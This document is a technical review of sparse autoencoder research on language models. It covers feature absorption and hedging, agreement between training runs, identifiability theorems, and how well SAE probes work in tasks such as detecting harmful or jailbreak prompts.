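Features of text often form hierarchies, and these cause a failure called absorption. According to Bal, Chanin and colleagues found it in language models. A latent that seems to represent a general concept does not activate on some inputs where the concept is clearly present, because a more specific latent represents the concept there instead. Changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not prevent this.

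Absorption can be the best solution for an SAE even on exactly linear data. Suppose "dog" and "border collie" have perpendicular atoms $d$ and $c$, each has strength 1 when active, and "border collie" is active only when "dog" is. The true code for a collie uses two latents. An SAE can instead use the atom $(d+c)/\sqrt2$ for its collie latent and the encoder weights $d-c$ for its dog latent. The dog latent then returns 1 for other dogs and 0 for collies, and the collie latent reconstructs $d+c$ by itself.

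Both solutions reconstruct the data exactly, but the second uses one latent for a collie instead of two. As with Smith's coloured shapes, this lowers the L1 penalty, and it lets a TopK SAE use the spare active latent for another feature. More data won't remove absorption, because absorption lowers the loss. Tang and colleagues add that a hierarchy creates points of this kind where training can get stuck. A researcher who relied on the dog latent would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent collies as dogs.

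Correlated features cause a different error, called hedging, when the SAE has fewer latents than there are features. Suppose two perpendicular features have strength 1, the second accompanies the first half of the time and never occurs alone, and the SAE has only one latent for both. If the latent's atom lies along the first feature, the average squared error is 0.5. Tilting the atom 32 degrees towards the second feature reduces the error to 0.19, but lowers the atom's cosine with the first feature to 0.85, which is too low to count as recovery in either Tang's or Bal's tests. If the second feature accompanied the first only 1% of the time, the best tilt would be about half a degree.

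When the researchers strengthened the correlations in *SynthSAEBench*, F1 scores fell only slightly. They suspect that most of the errors already came from the overlap between directions and from hierarchy, which is an extreme form of correlation. A bent feature also tilts its atom, so even a researcher who knew that an atom was tilted could not tell from the tilt alone whether correlation or nonlinearity had caused it.

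### Atoms that match but never fire

All these recovery scores compare directions, and an atom can have the right direction without detecting the feature. Bal tested for this by presenting each feature alone 500 times and checking whether the matched atom ever became active. In the repeatable runs, the SAE with four active atoms recovered all 22 features, but two of the matched atoms never fired for their feature. With 13 active atoms, three of the 18 recovered features had the same problem. (The abstract gives a figure of up to 77%, which comes from an earlier run and counts all 22 best matches, most of them too distant to pass the recovery test.)

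For the better SAE, the cause is superposition. The toy model stored two pairs of features, each pair in almost exactly opposite directions, with cosines of about $-0.9998$ and $-0.9999$. The SAE learned one atom for each pair. Because the recovery measure ignores sign, it counted both features in each pair as recovered, but ReLU lets the atom fire for only one of them. No atom detects the other feature, even though its best match has an absolute cosine of at least 0.9997.

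Steering the network's output with such an atom can still work even when monitoring with it fails completely. Pushing the activation along the negative of the atom switched the undetected feature on, with little effect on the other features. Matching features and atoms one to one, as *SynthSAEBench* does for its mean correlation coefficient, prevents the double counting but doesn't show that an atom fires.

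### The shapes an encoder can isolate

In all of these tests, each feature has a single direction. If features have other shapes, the choice of encoder matters in a new way. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) describes SAE encoders as projections onto sets of allowed codes. The encoder first computes a list of scores, $v = W(x-b)+c$, and then replaces it with a nearby code from the allowed set.

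For ReLU, the result is the closest list to $v$ with no negative entries. For TopK, it is the closest such list with at most $k$ nonzero entries. JumpReLU keeps each score above a threshold $\theta$ and drops the rest, which gives the nonnegative code that minimises

$$\|z-v\|^2 + \theta^2 \times (\text{number of active latents}).$$

With ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. Suppose three concepts form tight clusters along one ray, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. A latent can be active for the clusters at distances 2 and 3, or for all three, but none can be active for the middle cluster alone.

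A TopK encoder with $k = 1$ can isolate all three clusters. For example, if the scores at distance $t$ are $t$, $2t-1.5$ and $3t-4$, the first is largest at distance 1, the second at 2 and the third at 3. This depends on the constants in $c$, because without them, and with $b = 0$, the ranking of the scores is the same all along the ray. Training also does not favor this solution, because one atom along the ray already reconstructs all three clusters exactly. Hindupur and colleagues propose an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to the distance between the activation and learned points, which is a more natural way to pick out a compact cluster.

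TopK works poorly when concepts differ in dimension. With $k = 4$, an activation with equal components along ten perpendicular atoms loses 60% of its squared length, while one along a single atom needs only one of the four latents. ReLU and JumpReLU can use ten latents for the first activation and one for the second. So when two types of SAE find different concepts in the same network, the difference may come from the encoders' constraints.

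### Adding nonlinearity in steps

The Linear Representation Bench and *SynthSAEBench* both keep the activations exactly linear. *SynthSAEBench* leaves curved features to future work and notes that scoring SAEs on them is difficult. A more direct test of the linearity assumption would add a nonlinear term to such data and increase the term's strength $\eta$ from zero. SAEs already fall short at $\eta = 0$, so only a further drop in the score could be attributed to nonlinearity.

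The outcome would depend heavily on the recovery measure. Take the bent feature $z\,d + 0.2\,z^2 e$ again, with $z$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, but replace 0.2 with an adjustable $\beta$. The single atom with the smallest average squared error is tilted away from $d$ by an angle $\theta$, where

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{\beta/2}{1/3-\beta^2/5}.$$

Its cosine with $d$ stays above 0.95 until $\beta$ reaches 0.44, and above 0.90 until $\beta$ reaches 0.64. By the standard of the Linear Representation Bench, the SAE would therefore still count as having recovered a feature whose nonlinear part was 44% as large as its linear part at full intensity. If the SAE split the feature between two atoms, one of them might lie even closer to $d$. The nonlinearity might not lower F1 scores either, because the latent might still fire whenever the feature was active.

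Tests on artificial data also can't establish how closely real activations resemble that data. *SynthSAEBench* reproduces several patterns from SAEs on language models, such as the advantage of supervised probes and the good detection but poor reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs. The researchers take this as a sign that their results apply to language models too. The match shows that nonlinearity isn't needed to explain those patterns, but nonlinear activations might also produce them. The researchers chose the overlap between directions to match their estimate for a billion features in Gemma 2 2B. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has, how strongly they correlate or how deep their hierarchies are.

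## Training the same autoencoder twice

Researchers can train an SAE twice and check whether both runs learn the same atoms, even though nobody can compare those atoms with the language model's true features. Measured agreement between runs ranges from poor to fairly good, depending on the SAE and the rule for matching atoms. A 2026 theorem states when two runs must agree, without assuming that the network's features are linear.

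### How many latents two runs share

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with larger dictionaries and found much less agreement between runs. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random starting weights.

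Latents have no natural order, so the researchers paired them across the two autoencoders with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the atoms. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents met both conditions. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

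Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight. Some unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1, but the closest latent in the second run had a similarity of only 0.10. A clear interpretation therefore does not show that another run would find the same latent.

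### Why other measurements are higher

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should routinely report consistency between runs, and that it can be high with the right architecture and settings. They also used Pythia-160M, training SAEs with 16,384 latents on 500 million tokens. The average absolute cosine similarity of paired atoms was 0.80 for TopK SAEs, whereas it would be about 0.14 for two random dictionaries of this size.

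The results differ partly because the two papers measured agreement differently. A pair of atoms with cosine 0.6 adds 0.6 to Song's average but nothing to Paulo and Belrose's count, which also requires the encoder directions to match. The measure can't explain the whole difference, because 83% of the pairs in Song's experiment had a cosine above 0.58. Song and colleagues also used half as many latents, studied a different part of the network, and kept the most consistent of several settings for each type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree less and that longer training increases agreement, so Song's smaller dictionary should have increased agreement, while the shorter training should have reduced it.

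In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms on GPT-2. They counted an atom as reappearing in another run if any atom there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. On average, an atom reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of atoms were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Training on 10 billion tokens still left about 8% of atoms unstable.

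All three studies found that latents that fire often tend to be more consistent. In Song's experiment, the average similarity of a pair rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common.

Studies disagree about which architecture is most consistent between runs. Song and colleagues found that TopK and its BatchTopK variant were, but the standard SAE in their experiment had many latents that rarely fired, which lowered its average consistency. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU and an L1 penalty, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues, whose ReLU SAE had 81% stable atoms and 0.3% unstable ones. That ReLU SAE explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK with a similar number of active latents.

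### Unstable atoms from exactly linear data

Two runs can disagree even when the activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, so disagreement doesn't by itself show that the activations lack this structure. Paulo and Belrose suggest that nonlinear features might also cause disagreement, because different runs might settle on different ways of approximating them.

Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 atoms, with eight active at a time. Eighty atoms pointed in generic directions and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 generic atoms almost perfectly in every run, but an atom learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. Several pairs of directions in the plane can describe the same point, as in the earlier example of three atoms in a plane, though the runs could still agree on the plane itself.

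The unstable atoms in GPT-2 may have a similar cause. They changed from run to run but spanned nearly the same subspace. However, that subspace had an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's width, compared with 80% for the stable atoms, so agreement on it is weaker evidence than agreement on a plane would be.

The unstable latents also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of each kind, with four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate for how rarely the unstable ones fire. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

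The control was the same experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable atoms disappeared, although many latents still received descriptions that scored well. Checking consistency between runs can therefore reveal a problem that automated interpretation misses.

### Matching atoms but different codes

These comparisons are all between directions. Nelson and colleagues also compared the codes by measuring support overlap, the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. Their TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M had an average cosine of 0.813 between paired atoms but a support overlap of only 0.398. With 40 latents active in each run, that means about 23 were active in both.

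Their Theorem 3.2 shows that codes can differ even if the atoms match exactly. Take a dictionary with four atoms in a plane:

$$(1,0), \quad (0,1), \quad \frac{(2,1)}{\sqrt5}, \quad \frac{(1,2)}{\sqrt5}.$$

The point $(1,1)$ is the sum of the first two atoms, each with coefficient 1, and also of the last two, each with coefficient 0.745. If coefficients may be negative, one encoder can always use the first pair and another can always use the second. The two encoders have the same dictionary, number of active latents and reconstruction, but their supports are disjoint.

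The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist. Nelson and colleagues' construction puts every atom in a subspace of only $k$ dimensions, which is very unlike a trained dictionary. The construction shows that a stable dictionary is not enough, but not how often trained SAEs have this problem.

### RIP on observed supports

The restricted isometry property (RIP) would rule out such ambiguity, but checking it for all combinations of active atoms is impractical. Nelson and colleagues therefore define an approximate RIP that covers only combinations the SAE uses on the data. For any two activations, the dictionary must nearly preserve the length of every code built from the atoms active on either one, with the same limits $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$ on squared length as in ordinary RIP.

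To measure how far a set $S$ of atoms is from perpendicular, they use

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\;\sum_{j\in S,\,j\neq i}(d_i\cdot d_j)^2.$$

This measure sums each atom's squared dot products with the others and averages the sums. Examining every pair of activations would take too long, so the calculation uses only the 80 latents with the largest encoder outputs on each activation, which is twice the number that are active.

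Eighty random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.10. The TopK SAE for Pythia scored 0.18, so the atoms it uses together overlap more than random ones. The score is an average, whereas $\delta$ depends on the worst code. Even the random directions have a $\delta$ of about 0.75, despite their low score.

### When two runs must agree

Theorem 3.6 takes two SAEs trained on activations from the same distribution. They must meet these conditions:

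- both reconstruct every activation to within $\varepsilon$
- both dictionaries satisfy approximate RIP with the same $\delta$ below 1
- for every atom, there are two observed supports that have only that atom in common, and any two atoms also occur in supports with no overlap
- the coefficients on each support vary in all $k$ directions

If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the atoms then match one to one, apart from sign, and each pair differs by at most

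$$\frac{4\sqrt{k}}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}\left(1+\frac{2}{\alpha}\right)\varepsilon, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1-\left(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2}.$$

Here $\zeta$ measures how far $k$ codes that share a support are from being linearly dependent. The two SAEs' codes also agree to within a multiple of $\varepsilon$. With everything else fixed, all disagreement vanishes as the reconstruction error goes to zero.

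The proof matches subspaces and then their intersections, as Garfinkle and Hillar did, but it compares two learned dictionaries instead of comparing a learned dictionary with a true one.

Nelson and colleagues found a gap in the proof while checking it in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. The original version assumed that each support had $k$ sufficiently varied codes, but the proof also requires those codes to share a support in the second SAE. They strengthened the assumption and repaired the proof. The Lean check does not cover the step that derives the varied codes from the new assumption.

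### Flat patches on a curved surface

The theorem assumes nothing about where the activations came from. They may lie on a curved surface, with the atoms in each support spanning a flat patch that approximates one region of it. Two runs can therefore agree even if the activations have no linear ground truth.

Requiring a small residual partly restores the linearity assumption, though. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, every activation is exactly a sparse sum of the learned atoms. A dictionary of fixed size always leaves some error on a surface that is curved everywhere, so the theorem can't guarantee zero disagreement.

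Covering the surface with more atoms may not help. Suppose $N$ atoms cover a circle, with one active at a time. The largest residual shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. But neighbouring atoms also become nearly parallel, and the residual that the theorem allows shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/N^3$. No number of atoms satisfies the theorem's condition. This fits the earlier finding that two runs can place their atoms at different angles around a circle.

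A slightly bent feature can meet the condition. In the best case, with perpendicular atoms ($\delta = 0$), the limit on the residual is

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\zeta}{24\sqrt{k}}.$$

For $k = 1$ and $\zeta = 1$, this is 0.042. If a feature contributes $z\,d + 0.1\,z^2e$, with $z$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, its best single atom leaves a residual of at most 0.025, so two SAEs can meet the theorem's conditions on these data. Both would learn an atom tilted about 4 degrees from $d$, and their agreement would not show that the feature's contribution follows a curve.

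The limit is much tighter for an SAE with 40 active latents. If activations have length 1 and there is no bias, the residual can be at most 0.0066 even in the best case. The typical residual of the TopK SAE on Pythia is 0.41, about 60 times as large. The guaranteed value of $\zeta$ is also far below 1, because a shared support may contain only one part in $3\times10^{96}$ of the possible codes. The theorem therefore shows which properties favour agreement but doesn't guarantee any agreement for these SAEs.

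### Three changes to the autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK SAE in three ways to bring it closer to these conditions.

The first change allows negative coefficients. The encoder keeps the $k$ outputs with the largest absolute values, so one atom can represent both a direction and its opposite. A standard SAE needs two nearly opposite atoms to do this, and the pair violates approximate RIP if both are in use.

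The second adds the overlap score above to the training loss, so that training favours dictionaries whose atoms are closer to perpendicular.

The third replaces the one-step encoder, which may miss the right code even with a correct dictionary. The new encoder makes five passes, each of which corrects the previous code:

$$z^{(t)} = \mathrm{AbsTopK}\big(Sz^{(t-1)} + W(x-b)\big).$$

AbsTopK is the signed selection from the first change, and $S$ is a learned matrix that lets active latents adjust one another's values.

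They tested each version on artificial activations and on Pythia-160M, with 768 dimensions, 4,096 atoms and 40 active latents in both cases. The artificial data came from random directions, with no noise. Each change in the table includes the ones above it.

| Version | Squared error, artificial | Support overlap, artificial | Squared error, Pythia | Support overlap, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
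| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 |
| Signed coefficients | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 |
| Overlap penalty | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 |
| Multi-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 |

On the artificial data, the full version gave almost identical codes in every run. Part of the improvement came from the design of the test, because the true coefficients were negative as often as positive. A standard TopK SAE would have needed 8,192 atoms to represent them, but it had only 4,096.

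The signed SAE had already learned a stable dictionary, with an average cosine of 0.935 between runs. When Nelson and colleagues replaced its one-step encoder with a greedy multi-step search, the support overlap rose from 0.487 to 0.914. So in this case, the one-step encoder caused most of the disagreement between runs about which features were active.

On Pythia, signed coefficients improved stability the most but slightly worsened reconstruction. The multi-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but also the lowest overlap, with about 22 of 40 latents in common, so a researcher who chose by reconstruction error would have picked the least stable SAE. Its atoms also agreed less, with an average cosine of 0.797, compared with 0.873 for the signed version.

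### What the gap between artificial and real data shows

The multi-step SAE almost solved an artificial problem of the same size, but its typical residual on Pythia was 0.38. This failure must be due at least partly to differences between real activations and the artificial ones. Either Pythia's activations aren't close to sums of 40 atoms from a dictionary of 4,096, or training could not find that dictionary.

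Neither possibility implies nonlinear features. The network may use far more than 4,096 features, the number active may vary, and some may overlap or occur together much more than others. When Nelson and colleagues drew the true directions in clusters instead of uniformly, the support overlap of the multi-step version fell from 0.997 to 0.873, although the activations were still exactly linear. Song and colleagues gave an SAE only 80 latents for 800 features, and the similarity between runs was 0.60, again on exactly linear data.

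Nelson and colleagues suspect that most of the remaining instability on real activations comes from optimisation, since the multi-step encoder is expressive enough to reduce the error. They also mention that the dictionary may be too small. A more flexible encoder may also find more ways to fit the same activation, as matching pursuit did on *SynthSAEBench*, where better reconstruction came with worse atoms. The experiments on Pythia can't separate these explanations from nonlinearity, because real activations differ from the artificial ones in many ways at once.

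### Giving the atoms an order

The ordered SAE, which Wang and colleagues proposed in December 2025, is meant to make training runs agree by giving every atom a fixed rank. Training repeatedly cuts the dictionary off after a random number of atoms and measures the reconstruction error using only the atoms that remain. The first atoms have to be useful on their own, so they tend to represent common features. A Matryoshka SAE applies the same idea to a few groups of latents rather than to each atom.

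On Wang and colleagues' artificial data, the average similarity between runs was 0.664, compared with 0.572 for a standard TopK SAE. Similarity to the true atoms rose much more, from 0.479 to 0.814.

The results on real models were mixed. With 4,096 latents on Gemma 2 2B, the earliest atoms and the order of the atoms were more consistent than in Matryoshka SAEs, but the atoms agreed less well over the whole dictionary. Later atoms are used in fewer of the shortened reconstructions, so they get a weaker training signal.

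A fixed order can also favour the wrong atoms. Suppose two features never occur together, always have strength 1, and have atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.8. The first is active on 60% of inputs and the second on 40%, and the SAE can use only one latent per input. The true dictionary has no error when both atoms are available, but an average squared error of 0.4 when only the first is. If these two cases are equally likely in training, its average loss is 0.2. An SAE that uses a single atom between the two directions for every input has a loss of about 0.10 in both cases, so minimising the training loss favours it over the true dictionary.

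This example contradicts a lemma that Wang and colleagues use to prove their recovery theorem. The lemma states that any dictionary with the lowest ordered loss also gives the best full reconstruction. Their results on artificial data show that ordering can still help in practice, but in a case like this one, every successful run would merge the two features in the same way.

### When every run makes the same mistake

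Based on experiments on synthetic data, Song and colleagues describe agreement between runs as a practical lower bound on agreement with the true atoms. In one experiment with 160 latents for 80 features, the runs scored 0.77 for agreement with one another and 0.95 for agreement with the true atoms. The second score is higher partly because it counts only the 80 best-matching latents.

The standard SAE in Wang and colleagues' experiment violates this bound, because its runs agreed with one another better than with the truth, which suggests a shared error. If each run's atom had a cosine of $c$ with the true one and the errors pointed in unrelated directions, two runs would have a cosine of only about $c^2$ with each other, which is less than $c$. For the ordered SAE, $0.814^2$ is 0.663, and the observed agreement is 0.664, so its errors could well be independent. For the standard SAE, the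 same calculation gives only 0.23, compared with an observed 0.572, so most of its agreement must have another source. Atoms that every run recovers correctly may account for some of it, but they would also raise the agreement with the truth.

The loss function may cause some of the errors that runs share, because absorption and the tilted atom of a bent feature can both lower the loss in every run.

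The encoder can also create agreement between runs. On Pythia, the supports of Nelson and colleagues' signed SAEs overlapped by 0.631, but the overlap was only 0.398 when a greedy search selected latents from the same dictionaries. Some of the agreement therefore probably came from the way the encoders select latents.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose therefore think that an earlier success in matching latents between layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on the shared seed.

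Changing the seed can't reveal an error that comes from the loss, the architecture or the data. Wang and colleagues also changed the data, training SAEs for Pythia-70M on two text collections to compare the resulting dictionaries. This comparison can expose features that depend on one collection, but the SAEs all have the same loss function and the same kind of encoder.

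## What users of sparse autoencoders lose

Most people who use an SAE want to answer a specific question, such as whether a user is asking for something harmful or which concept to change to alter an answer. They don't need the whole dictionary to be correct for this, but drawing such conclusions from a latent still requires some of the same assumptions as the recovery theorems.

| Claim | What has to be true |
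|---|---|
| The dictionary covers everything the network represents | The residual contains nothing that matters for the task |
| A silent latent means that the concept is absent | One latent covers the concept's whole range, and the encoder activates it every time |
| Changing a latent changes only that concept | The atom belongs to one feature, and features add |
| A latent is a unit of the network's own computation | The data determine the atoms, training finds them, and later layers use them |
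| A finding carries over to another SAE or to new data | Other trainings find the same atom, and it keeps its meaning on the new data |

SAEs have done poorly in several tests of these claims on language models, but nonlinearity is rarely the clearest explanation.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on whether SAEs help detect harmful requests. They trained classifiers on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to make a model comply. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with different jailbreaks. Some of these prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capitals.

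Even on the new prompts, a linear probe on the activations had an AUC above 0.999, meaning that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training data well. Probes on about 20 latents did fit it, but on the new prompts they were clearly worse than the linear probe. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

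The team had expected the opposite, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents has less room to learn accidental patterns. To find out whether the SAE had lost information, they also trained linear probes on its full reconstruction. These scored only 0.002 lower than the ordinary probes on test prompts like the training ones, but 0.048 lower on the new prompts, which suggests that the SAE had lost information needed there. On the new prompts, the reconstruction probes put about one pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with at most one in 1,000 for the ordinary probes.

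Harmful intent was linearly readable, so a failure of linear readout can't explain the result. Other kinds of nonlinearity may have contributed to the information loss, but the experiment doesn't test for them. Smith and colleagues suggest that the SAE may lack some directions or represent them poorly, that it may represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones, or that harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts.

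If harmful intent does combine many concepts, a sparse probe would fail even with a perfect dictionary. Suppose harmful intent is the sum of 200 independent features with equal variance. A linear probe could read this sum from the activation, but the best sparse probe on 20 latents would have a correlation of only $\sqrt{20/200}$, or about 0.32, with the sum. The linear representation hypothesis doesn't limit how many features a human concept can combine.

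### The same comparison on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page. They tested whether adding SAE probes to a researcher's five standard methods helps. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the test scores of the two choices.

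With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAEs also gave no average gain when data were scarce or when one answer was rare, although the researchers had expected them to help more in those cases. When the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels at random, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression, a linear method.

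Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. They used each latent's maximum activation over the whole prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni's team switched to the maximum, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets instead of 2.2%, but the share fell to 8.7% once the competing methods could also use the whole prompt.

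Logistic regression on the activations, a linear method, beat SAE probes on average in every condition, so these results don't point to nonlinearity either. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks users care about.

### When a latent stays silent

One of the 113 tasks was to tell whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. The latent didn't activate on the French phrase at all. Its automatically generated description was "mentions of living rooms", so a user could easily take its failure to activate as evidence that a French text doesn't mention one. The network may well have a separate feature for the English phrase, in which case the SAE is right and the description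 is too broad.

A latent can also fail to fire because of absorption, which happens even with exactly linear features, or it may match a concept's direction without ever firing for that concept. Bal compared 83 concepts with a published SAE for GPT-2 and found a close match for seven, but one of those seven latents never fired when its concept was present. A few atoms were also the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, so a nearest match alone is weak evidence of what a latent detects.

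A third reason a latent may stay inactive is that the network represents the feature on a curve. Suppose a company wants to detect when a conversation reveals somebody's age, and the network represents age on a curve, as Llama 3.1 8B seems to. In this example, the ages from 0 to 100 are equally spaced along an arc of a unit circle, from 30 to 150 degrees. If the text reveals no age, age contributes zero to the network's activations.

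Three JumpReLU latents cover the arc, with both their atoms and their encoder directions at 50, 90 and 130 degrees. Each fires when the activation's component along its direction exceeds 0.906, which means within 25 degrees at full strength. If all ages are equally common, the possible monitors perform as follows:

| Monitor | Ages it detects | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Middle latent, active at all | 29 to 71 | 42% |
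| Middle latent, above 0.95 | 35 to 65 | 30% |
| Any of the three latents | 0 to 100 | 100% |
| Linear probe at 90 degrees, above 0.2 | 0 to 100 | 100% |

A researcher who looks at the middle latent's strongest examples will see people of about 50. The latent has no false positives, and it misses no cases if every test conversation clearly reveals an age between 30 and 70, but it never fires for a child. If the text only hints at an age, so that the contribution has half its usual length, none of the three latents fires, while the linear probe still returns at least 0.25 and detects every case.

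Using all three latents solves the problem at full strength, but the researcher has to know that they belong together. The outer two never fire together, and their atoms have a cosine of only 0.17.

In this example, the latent misses cases because the feature has no single direction. The probe works because a linear function can still separate ages from no age. If the curve were a full circle around the origin, no linear probe could separate every age from the origin, which represents no age.

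### What else changes when a latent changes

A researcher steers a model with a latent by adding a multiple of the latent's atom to the activation. This changes a single feature only if the atom points exactly in that feature's direction. In the earlier example of hedging, correlation between two features tilted an atom by 32 degrees. Adding one unit of that atom adds 0.85 units of the intended feature and 0.53 of the other, even though the activations are exactly linear.

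Nonadditivity causes a different error. When only the second feature is on, the activation $(z_1, z_2, z_1z_2)$ from the earlier example is $(0,1,0)$. Adding an atom along the first coordinate changes it to $(1,1,0)$, but the network would have produced $(1,1,1)$ if both features had been present. Later layers therefore receive a vector that the network never produces by itself, and their response may not show what the first feature normally does.

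Tests of editing on real models have usually allowed changes to many latents at once. One such test uses a trained selection of latents and replaces their values for Paris with their values for Tokyo. The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about Paris, such as the language spoken there. The score is the average of success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5.

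### How well random directions score

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares trained SAEs with partly random ones on this editing test and several others. If the tests measure whether an SAE has found the network's features, the trained SAEs should score much higher.

They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one restricted version, the atoms were random and fixed, and only the encoder learned. In another, the encoder directions were random and fixed. In a third, the atoms could move, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These are the scores for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents:

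| Version | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Atoms near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random atoms | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

To test interpretability, a language model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to predict which texts would activate the latent. Detection accuracy was 90% for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the version whose atoms stayed near their random start, compared with 50% for random guessing. Even with random encoder directions, about 30% of latents scored above 70%.

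Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the restricted SAEs match the trained ones. The 0.55 for editing with random atoms is barely above the score they would get with no edit. At layer 19, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the close scores there show only that none of the edits worked. Across the models, layers and types of SAE they tested, the trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on detection and editing.

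In the version with atoms near their random start, the atoms can also still align substantially with features. A cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction lets an atom turn by up to 37 degrees. This is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction, whereas a random atom in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature almost certainly lies outside the range that any atom can reach, which rules out an exact match but not a large partial one.

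Random encoder directions are the cleaner control for detection because the encoder determines when a latent fires. Picking the best of 73,728 latents with these untrained directions gives a score of 0.64. A trained latent that detects a concept with 72% accuracy does better, but the margin is too small to establish that the latent is a unit of the network's computation. Shi and colleagues similarly point out that the network does not necessarily use a feature that people can describe well. Claims about the network's computation require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour.

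Scores and recovery can diverge even when the data are linear. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with some features far more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three types only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. They present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs.

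### Correlations that arise by chance

Even if every latent were meaningful, a user who searched thousands of them for a concept would find some that matched by chance. If none of the 32,768 latents in an SAE had anything to do with sentiment, testing each at the usual 5% level would flag about 1,600 of them.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies a statistical method called knockoffs to this problem. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent's values. It has the same correlations with the other latents as the original, but the procedure that creates it doesn't use the labels. A classifier then receives all the originals and all the copies, and the score for latent $j$ is

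$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|,$$

the size of the original's weight minus the size of the copy's. If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, its copy is as likely to win as the original. The number of copies that win by at least some margin $t$ therefore estimates how many useless originals win by that margin. The method chooses the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{copies that win by at least } t}{\text{originals that win by at least } t} \le 0.1.$$

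Enkhbayar applied this method to 4,096 sentences from film reviews and the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M. It selected 129 latents, so at most 11 copies can have outscored their originals by the margin required for selection.

The 10% limit applies to the average over many repetitions of the procedure, not to this set of 129 latents. It also requires that swapping a latent with its copy leave the joint distribution unchanged. The guarantee is approximate at best, because the copies in this study came from a Gaussian distribution and are almost never exactly zero, whereas one of the top ten selected latents is zero on about 95% of inputs.

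Some of the 75% of latents that were not selected may still be useful, although Enkhbayar describes that 75% as noise or spurious correlations. Several latents that cover one curve may share the same information, so that none of them gets a large weight.

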